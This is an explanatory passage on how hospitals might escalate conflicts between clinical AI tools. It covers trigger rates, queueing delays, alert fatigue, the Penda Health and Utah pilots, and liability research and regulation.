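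An escalation rule can also require both a disagreement and high stakes. If two tools disagree about fluid in an injured knee but the treatment is the same either way, this rule would avoid an unnecessary phone call at night.

### Choosing the recipient

Sending the case back to the same clinician is quickest, and that clinician knows the patient. But people who have already made up their minds often reject good advice. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, an independent tie-breaker was about twice as likely to reach the right answer when the AI had given it.

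A specialist adds knowledge as well as independence, but may be busy or asleep. A multidisciplinary meeting brings several specialties together, which suits a patient whose conditions fall under different tools. A weekly meeting, like the one at the breast unit in Bath, only works for decisions that can wait a week.

Older, non-AI alerts have sometimes reached the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital prompt to check a newly admitted patient's home medicines. The prompt also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, some doctors who overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease wrote that the matter belonged to another physician.

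Departments can also respond very differently to the same alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians accepted it in 72 of 75 instances (96%), while family and internal medicine clinicians accepted it in 485 of 1,008 (48%). The gap doesn't show that one group was more careful, because the patients and the available alternatives probably differed too.

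The doctor who escalates a case should ask a question the recipient can answer. For example, "Should Ruth have fluid now, given her wet lungs and blood pressure of 94 over 50?" gives the intensive care doctor a specific decision to make, whereas "The tools disagree about Ruth" would force them to start from the beginning. If there is time, the recipient should form a view before hearing the first doctor's plan.

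### When a review is worth the wait

Escalation is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes:

escalate if (chance of error without review − chance of error with review) × harm of an error > cost of review + cost of delay

The figures below are invented, and all use the same points scale. The emergency is Ruth's fluid. The routine case is a patient who feels well but has a small lung nodule on which two tools disagree.

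| | Ruth: intensive care doctor | Nodule: one radiologist | Nodule: weekly meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error without review | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of error with review | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| Harm of an error | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Benefit of review | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of reviewers' time | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost of delay | 4 (20 minutes) | 0.1 (1 day) | 0.7 (7 days) |
| Benefit minus costs | 10 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

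All three reviews pass the test, but the nodule should go to the radiologist. The meeting makes fewer errors, but the difference is too small to justify several specialists' time. A hospital should therefore compare the possible recipients instead of choosing the first one that passes.

The formula also gives a time limit. Waiting does Ruth 0.2 points of harm a minute, so after 70 minutes the harm reaches 14 points and the review no longer helps. If the interim treatment halved that rate, the limit would be 140 minutes.

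High uncertainty alone does not justify a review. If the intensive care doctor would also be wrong 40% of the time, the review has no benefit. A hospital can estimate these error rates only if it has recorded what reviewers decided and what happened to the patients. Until then, the formula is mainly a way to make people state their assumptions.

### How triggers add up

Suppose three tools each flag 5% of patients, independently of one another, and any flag sends the patient for review:

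share reviewed = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 14.3%

If three tools each flag 5% of patients and any flag triggers a review, between 5% and 15% of patients will need one, depending on how often the tools flag the same patients. If the tools are independent, the share is about 14%, which is close to the worst case. With ten independent tools, 40% of patients would need a review, even though each maker could truthfully say that its tool flags only one patient in 20.

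To keep the total at 5% with three tools, the hospital would have to limit each one to about 1.7%. Requiring two flags would cut the total to 0.7%, but it would be a bad rule for gaps in coverage such as Ruth's clip, which only the bleeding tool should flag.

### What happens to the queue

The simplest queueing model has one arbiter, who takes cases in order of arrival:

average time to a decision = 1 / (cases the arbiter can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

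An arbiter who averages ten minutes a case can handle six an hour. When 3.6 cases arrive an hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (6 − 3.6) hours, or 25 minutes. When 5.5 arrive, it is 1 / (6 − 5.5) hours, or two hours. A 53% increase in arrivals therefore makes the time to a decision almost five times as long. Arbitrations rose by the same percentage when an AI replaced the second reader in the London screening study.

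Adding tools can have this effect even if no one decides to escalate more. The table is for a hypothetical department that sees 25 patients an hour, where each tool flags 5% of them.

| Tools | Patients flagged | Cases per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 3.6 | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.6 | 44 minutes |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5.7 | 2.9 hours |
| 6 | 26.5% | 6.6 | Keeps growing |

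The model makes several assumptions:

- Cases arrive at random, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- The arbiter has no other work, and no case leaves the queue undecided.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle to its average.

Real delays may be shorter or longer. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average at 5.5 cases an hour would be 65 minutes instead of two hours. A queue this busy also takes days to reach its long-run average, so a shift that starts with no backlog would have shorter waits. But patients often arrive in bursts, and an on-call specialist usually has other work, both of which make delays longer.

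Under the same assumptions, an unnecessary escalation delays other patients much more when the arbiter is busy. At 3.6 cases an hour, one extra case adds about 37 minutes to other patients' combined wait. At 5.5 cases an hour, it adds 22 hours. Ruth's review would no longer be worth a two-hour wait, so too many minor cases could make the rule useless for the patients who need it most.

Taking urgent cases first would protect Ruth, but people with less urgent problems would wait longer. A second arbiter would help everyone. At 5.5 cases an hour, the average time to a decision would fall from two hours to 13 minutes. Each arbiter would then be idle more than half the time, which a manager might mistake for waste.

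### Alert fatigue

A queue delays cases, but too many alerts can stop staff from considering cases at all. This happens through alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to warnings because so many have proved unimportant. Most of the evidence concerns older drug alerts that follow fixed rules.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, about 44 of them (92%) clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept all the clinically significant alerts, they would make up about four of the remaining 12 per admission.

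*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more alerts and described a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The busiest wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses, so the alerts may not be the only cause.

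*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, because the alert may be a duplicate or the patient a known exception. Doctors overrode the kidney disease alert 742 of 1,243 times (60%). Their most common reason was that they planned to remeasure the patient's blood pressure, which is often sensible.

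A low number of complaints can also be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that measured only satisfaction might conclude that its alerts were working well.

Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, asking clinicians to justify overriding the most serious ones, and suppressing alerts that a particular prescriber usually rejects. The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing found each feasible in single-site studies. The last could be dangerous because a doctor who habitually rejects good advice would stop receiving it.

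Another proposal is to make clinicians confirm their decision with an extra click. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report in *SimClinician* that this raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 23% and kept escalations below 9%. But their psychologists were computer simulations, programmed to accept the AI's answer when their inclination to override it was weak. The higher acceptance may largely reflect that programming, and would benefit patients only if the AI was right.

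### An AI that checks clinicians' notes

None of the studies described here tests a complete escalation rule for several conflicting tools. The best evidence on a deployed rule concerns one AI tool at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a non-physician with three years of training and a year's internship.

The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It runs whenever the officer finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The alert gives a reason and suggests an action, but the officer still decides, so the escalation goes to the clinician already seeing the patient.

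*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of an unfinished note, which produced another red alert. Penda also had to stop the tool from issuing red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were normal in such short visits.

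The alerts had little effect on the final check until Penda made the tool faster and began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Penda also ran the tool silently for officers without access to it, to see what alerts they would have received. At first, the final check was red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. After the changes, the figure fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians who graded a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

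The grades also show how well the colours worked as a trigger for review. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours ranked visits correctly by error rate, but a rule that reviewed only red visits would miss many errors. These rates are rough because two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error.

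### Did patients benefit?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, summer 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with the tool and 51 without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

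Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the trial did not show a benefit because the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment. Before adjustment, slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure. Adjusting was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and the raw totals could mislead if failures were more common at some clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and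 585.

The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. It was optimistic to expect such a large drop from a tool that gives advice in visits that mostly go well anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

In records of 2,000 visits graded by Kenyan family physicians, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the gain for treatment plans was similar. But the graders did not see the patients, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. The trial found no significant improvement in antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

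The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. So the trigger was fairly good, but sending the alert back to the same clinician left much of its advice unused. Nobody tested whether a senior colleague would have done better with the alerts the officers rejected.

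The trial may have understated any benefit for two reasons. It offered no incentives for using the tool, whereas the earlier rollout had relied on coaching. It also began four days after that rollout ended, in the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts.

The tool added little burden. It cost about four US cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told the broadcaster that a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to find a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. Finding one such defect can matter a great deal to a family without changing the average in a trial of this size.

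### AI that hands patients to physicians

In a Utah state pilot that began in January 2026, an AI from the health technology company Doctronic processes repeat prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The AI does the first assessment, and a rule determines when a physician must take over. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system checks a national prescription database and sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

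The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists broader triggers: a case outside the guidelines, clinical complexity and conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. A similar agreement with another company, Legion, covers psychiatric drugs. According to the department, the triggers in that agreement include suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request. These triggers are easier to audit than "clinical complexity" because a reviewer can check, for example, whether the patient was pregnant.

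TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The table converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 66 | 19 |
| Physician disagreed | 6 (wanted more information) | 9 (considered it overcautious) |

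By the reviewing physicians' standard, about 26 of every 100 requests needed more than an automatic renewal, and the AI escalated 19 of them, or roughly three-quarters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two accepted 97% of the AI's proposed renewals. Counting those renewals as correct would raise the share of necessary escalations the AI caught to about 90%, but this standard is generous because the second review could only change results in the AI's favour.

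The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. Utah has begun an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

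The state's AI office welcomes overcaution in a new system, which is sensible as long as the patient still has medicine left. For someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets, a needless escalation could mean missed doses, so a rule for repeat prescriptions should specify whether the patient can have a few days' supply while waiting.

Both agreements reduce human review in stages. Physicians must approve Legion's first 250 renewals before they reach the pharmacy and agree with more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after those reach the pharmacy and must agree with more than 99%. Monthly random samples follow. These checks are good at finding common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 29% chance of finding none in all 1,250.

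The American College of Physicians has urged Utah's medical licensing board to oppose autonomous prescription renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Utah is nevertheless extending the approach with three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further repeat prescriptions, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

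First prescriptions need a different escalation rule from repeat prescriptions. With a repeat, a physician has already chosen the drug, the patient has already taken it, and continuing it for a few days is often safe while the patient waits for a decision. A new acne patient has no such history, so the AI's questions have to uncover every reason to escalate. But acne can usually wait a few days for a physician, so escalating when in doubt does little harm.

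## Who is responsible for the final decision

An escalation rule can determine which doctor decides about Ruth's fluid, but not whether that doctor has to justify going against a tool, or who is responsible if the treatment harms her. Nearly all the philosophy, law and experiments on these questions involve one clinician and one AI tool.

### Treating a contrary tool as a colleague

Philosophers call two people peers if they are about equally good at judging a question on the same evidence. Grote and Berens, whom *The Deception of Certainty* cites, applied the idea to doctors and algorithms. The argument that a contrary AI opinion should count as disagreement between peers runs like this:

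1. When two equally competent doctors reach different diagnoses from the same evidence, the disagreement alone gives neither a reason to think the other is the one who is wrong.
2. Each should therefore become less confident.
3. The doctor in charge may still reject the other opinion, but needs a justification, and a further opinion is a good way to get one.
4. A tool that is as accurate as a doctor is equally competent, so the same duty applies when the tool contradicts the doctor.

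Suppose a doctor and a tool answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If the tool is instead right 90% of the time, its chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) reject the fourth step but reach much the same conclusion. Under their "rule of disagreement", if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts a doctor's diagnosis, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. If the system agrees with enough confidence, the doctor doesn't need to do anything more.

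### Can a tool be a peer?

Kempt and Nagel object to the fourth step because a tool, unlike a colleague, can't give reasons. A colleague can explain which finding seemed decisive, and may change her mind when the doctor in charge points out something she overlooked. Some software shows which features most influenced a tool's output, but Kempt and Nagel think the doctor then has to supply the reasons by interpreting those features.

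A tool also can't take responsibility. Kempt and Nagel compare it to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the doctor in charge should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody is left to answer for it. A living colleague can argue about the case and share responsibility for the outcome.

Defenders of AI reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and society has rules for compensating people those drugs harm. Kempt and Nagel answer that relying on accuracy determines which opinion to follow without resolving the disagreement, and that nobody could then be responsible for a mistake.

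Whether an AI tool counts as a peer or as a source of data matters less for whether to check a disagreement than for who may settle it. If an accurate tool contradicts the doctor, that raises the chance that the doctor is wrong, whether or not the tool is a peer. Like an AI tool, a blood test comes without an explanation, but an unexpected result is still a good reason to look again. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* similarly said that AI output was data, like a reading from a heart monitor, and not a second opinion.

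The point about reasons has also weakened since 2022, because language models now give reasons and respond to counterarguments, though many gave up correct answers too easily in the persuasion experiments. The point about responsibility still stands, since no model can lose a licence or pay damages.

### What the rule of disagreement costs and misses

The rule closely resembles the tie-breaking confirmation tree, and both miss errors that the doctor and the tool share. The main difference is that Kempt and Nagel want the two physicians to discuss the case, while the tree relies on an independent answer.

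Second opinions also take time. Jongsma and Sand (2022), replying in *Agree to disagree*, expect disagreements to become more frequent as AI spreads, because hospitals adopt it partly to find abnormalities that physicians miss. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that doctors should identify the type of disagreement and the AI's role before deciding how to respond. This approach fits Ruth's case better than a single rule, because her possible bleed and the conflict over fluid are different kinds of problem.

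With several tools, the rule would apply more often than Kempt and Nagel may have intended. If two tools give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one answer must contradict the doctor's, so every such conflict would require another physician. But the rule would not apply to Ruth's possible bleed, because neither tool has given an answer firm enough to contradict the doctor's.

Many physicians would want a third opinion if they disagreed with an AI tool. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* asked what should happen if a physician and an equally accurate AI disagreed. Of the 162 who answered, 86 (53%) would request a third opinion, 72 would favour the physician and one would favour the AI. When asked about an AI more accurate than physicians, the share wanting a third opinion rose to 68% (108 of 160), and only 18 (11%) would favour the AI.

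### Blame for overruling and blame for following

A doctor who follows a wrong tool may be liable because the treatment was the doctor's decision, but overruling a correct tool leaves evidence that the doctor was shown the right answer. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, which describes a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls this a "no-win" position. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes the Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote the brief as saying that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

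If a radiologist dismisses a true alarm, the patient may die, whereas following a false one usually leads to an extra scan, which seldom results in a lawsuit. Acting on every alarm is therefore legally safer, even when most are false, as they were in the London screening study.

### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

The main experiment behind Bettelheim's article appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one version, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no"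 counted as siding with the patient.

The researchers varied whether the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, and participants sided with the patient considerably more often when it had. For the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, compared with about half when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and a little under two-thirds. A radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake did about as well as one who worked without AI, so the AI's agreement gave little protection.

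When participants learned that half of the tool's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell back to about half. The drop in the cancer case was much smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that records how often each tool's alarms are wrong may therefore help both its arbiters and any of its doctors who are sued.

A second experiment tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result affects how people judge the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI tool correctly flagged a bleed on the brain scan, the radiologist saw none, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of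 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions. Participants seem to have rewarded a more careful process, but the experiment can't show whether the independent first reading mattered or just the extra effort. According to Penn State's account of the study's published version, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, such changes to the workflow have drawbacks. Reading every scan twice takes time, but asking doctors to record an answer before they see the tool's may add little of it.

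### Does following AI protect a doctor?

In the missed-diagnosis experiments, the AI either was right or made the same mistake as the radiologist. Other research looks at treatment, where following a tool can itself lead to harm. Some legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be punished for following AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 US adults.

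*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

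Participants read about Ella, who has ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Ella comes to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

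| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The AI's support raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 points whether the doctor gave a standard or nonstandard dose. It made a clear difference to German physicians' ratings only when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points), and to the German public's only when the dose was standard (0.30 points). American and German physicians gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care.

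Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that when AI recommends nonstandard care, people judge accepting and rejecting the advice as equally reasonable. This conclusion is fairly secure for the two public samples. The evidence from physicians is weaker because their rating for accepting the advice could be up to 0.67 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the effects the researchers treat as important elsewhere in the study.

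These results are consistent with Bernstein's. In both sets of experiments, people judged doctors more harshly when an AI's recorded output disagreed with them. The treatment study also shows that an AI's agreement can modestly reduce how harshly people judge a doctor, even when the patient is harmed.

### From mock verdicts to real courts

These figures don't measure a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit. Participants read a short summary alone, without opposing lawyers, cross-examined experts, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. They answered only one question, about the standard of care. A real patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, which participants in the chemotherapy study were told to assume. Many disputes end before trial. These experiments are better evidence of which facts make people more likely to blame a doctor than of how often courts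 will find doctors liable.

Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the lack of real cases as a reason for using simulations.

None of the experiments included two tools that disagreed with each other. In Ruth's case, the language model recommended a diuretic and the sepsis recommender advised fluid. If the doctor gives fluid and her lungs fill, or gives a diuretic and her blood pressure collapses, a lawyer for her family could easily argue that the doctor went against one of the tools. As with escalation triggers, the problem grows with the number of tools, even if each one seldom contradicts the doctor.

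The defence could point out that another tool supported the decision, and the chemotherapy study suggests that this would help somewhat. It could also show that the tool that disagreed is often wrong. But jurors would know which tool turned out to be right, which the doctor couldn't have known when deciding. A note written at the time, explaining why the low blood pressure seemed more urgent than the wet lungs, would probably be better evidence of a careful decision than a count of the tools that agreed.

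Suing a tool's maker would not be simple either. A tool can be wrong about a patient without being defective, since one with 90% sensitivity will miss one bleed in ten even when it works as advertised. The maker could also argue that the doctor had another tool's correct answer on the same screen and chose to ignore it.

### How patients react

Patients' reactions add to the pressure on doctors. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan and randomly assigned each person to one of four results. The radiologist or the AI found either a 7-millimetre nodule, with a 1–2% risk of cancer, and recommended another scan in six months, or a 9-millimetre nodule, with a 5–15% risk, and recommended more imaging at once.

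| Result | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose the radiologist's recommendation | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone recommends waiting | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI both recommend waiting | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist recommends imaging now, AI recommends waiting | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist recommends waiting, AI recommends imaging now | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

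Support for the same advice to wait was about 15 percentage points lower when an AI had recommended more. Radiologists who recommended more than the AI did not lose support on average, but reactions were split. People who generally want every possible test, about 40% of the sample, liked these radiologists more, while those who prefer to avoid medical intervention, about 19%, disagreed with them more. The second group did not view a radiologist more favorably for recommending less than the AI, perhaps because they trusted the AI or because the word "cancer" frightened them.

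Participants did not know how accurate the radiologist or the AI was, and most were unlike the people who have lung screening. Madanay and colleagues expect real patients at high risk to find it especially hard to accept a radiologist who recommends less testing than the AI. If so, patients' opinions and mock jurors' verdicts would both push radiologists to recommend more tests.

The second experiment used conversations instead of test results. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' *When AI Disagrees* (2026), 135 US adults discussed everyday stress with a language model playing a doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. An AI assistant then agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain, which lowered trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but the doctor seem lazier.

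Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* says that disagreement made the doctor seem lazier, which differs from the paper's abstract. The abstract is the better guide. The experiment was small, the doctor was an AI, and the effects were associated with how human it seemed, so the results are a weak basis for predicting behaviour in a clinic.

The two experiments raise the question of what to tell patients. Cheng Chen, the second study's first author, suggests that a doctor could say one of the tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. This wording is gentle, but a patient might not realise that the tool had reached a different conclusion. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, recommends explaining why the AI might disagree, for example because its training data came mostly from people unlike the patient. Ruth's doctor could tell her daughter that one program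 looked at her mother's blood pressure and another at her lungs, and that the doctor has to weigh both. This would explain the conflict to the family without asking them to choose between the programs.

### What European and US rules require

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that prioritise emergency patients count as high-risk. So do many medical AI devices, because an independent body must assess them before sale.

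These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 deals with the oversight of each system and has no rule for two that conflict. It requires a second opinion only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers chose not to require the same for a diagnosis. A hospital could therefore have a competent person overseeing each of Ruth's tools and still have nobody responsible for resolving the conflict between them.

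US guidance on decision support answers a different question, which is whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration revised its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance in January 2026. Software for health professionals can avoid regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
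- It supports a professional's decision or gives recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Ruth's imaging tool fails the first condition. The sepsis recommender might not meet the last, because a doctor treating an emergency has little time to review anything. In the revised guidance, the FDA also relaxes its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. If one tool presented fluid as the only appropriate option and another presented a diuretic that way, at least one would not qualify. But the guidance applies to each tool separately, so nobody has to compare them. It also doesn't cover who is liable when a doctor follows the wrong recommendation.

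### Ways to share responsibility

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

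Arbiters need error rates to weigh one tool against another, so disclosure would help them whatever happens to liability. The liability shield needs more careful drafting. If it protected only doctors who followed an AI's advice, overruling a tool would become riskier by comparison, and doctors would have even more reason to accept advice they thought was wrong. A fair shield would have to cover reasonable decisions both to follow a tool and to overrule it.

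Another proposal would make the AI company a care provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group. States would license companies to deliver care through AI, including care without human supervision of each case. If a company's service treated a patient who relied on it, the company would have a provider–patient relationship with that patient, which normally brings a duty of care. However, if the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill this year and did not pass them.

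Europe's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient harmed by a defective AI tool would not have to prove that its maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. But the patient must show that a tool was defective, and a single wrong answer would not normally be enough.

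| Arrangement | Who would answer for a tool's error | What remains unclear when two tools conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician has the final say | Mainly the clinician | Whether choosing one tool over the other was reasonable |
| AMA's proposal | Mainly the developer and its insurer | Whether the shield covers a clinician who rejected the tool that was right |
| Licensed AI provider | The licensed company | Which company is treating the patient if two give opposite advice |
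| Revised EU product liability | The maker, if the tool is defective | Whether either tool was defective, or only the combination was unsafe |

The table omits the hospital, although it often has the most control over conflicts between tools. The hospital decides which tools run side by side, can compare their results across thousands of patients, and can write the escalation rule. A developer can't test its tool against every product a hospital might buy, and a doctor can't redesign the system while treating patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that resolving disagreement takes a structured procedure as well as more information. Holding hospitals responsible for not having such a procedure would give them a reason to create one. Doctors would still be responsible for careless decisions they made while following it.

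This division has limits. Ruth's hospital probably bought the imaging tool, the deterioration score and the sepsis recommender, but the doctor may have opened the language model on a phone. If the hospital neither supplied nor permitted the model, it could fairly argue that it is responsible only for the other three tools.
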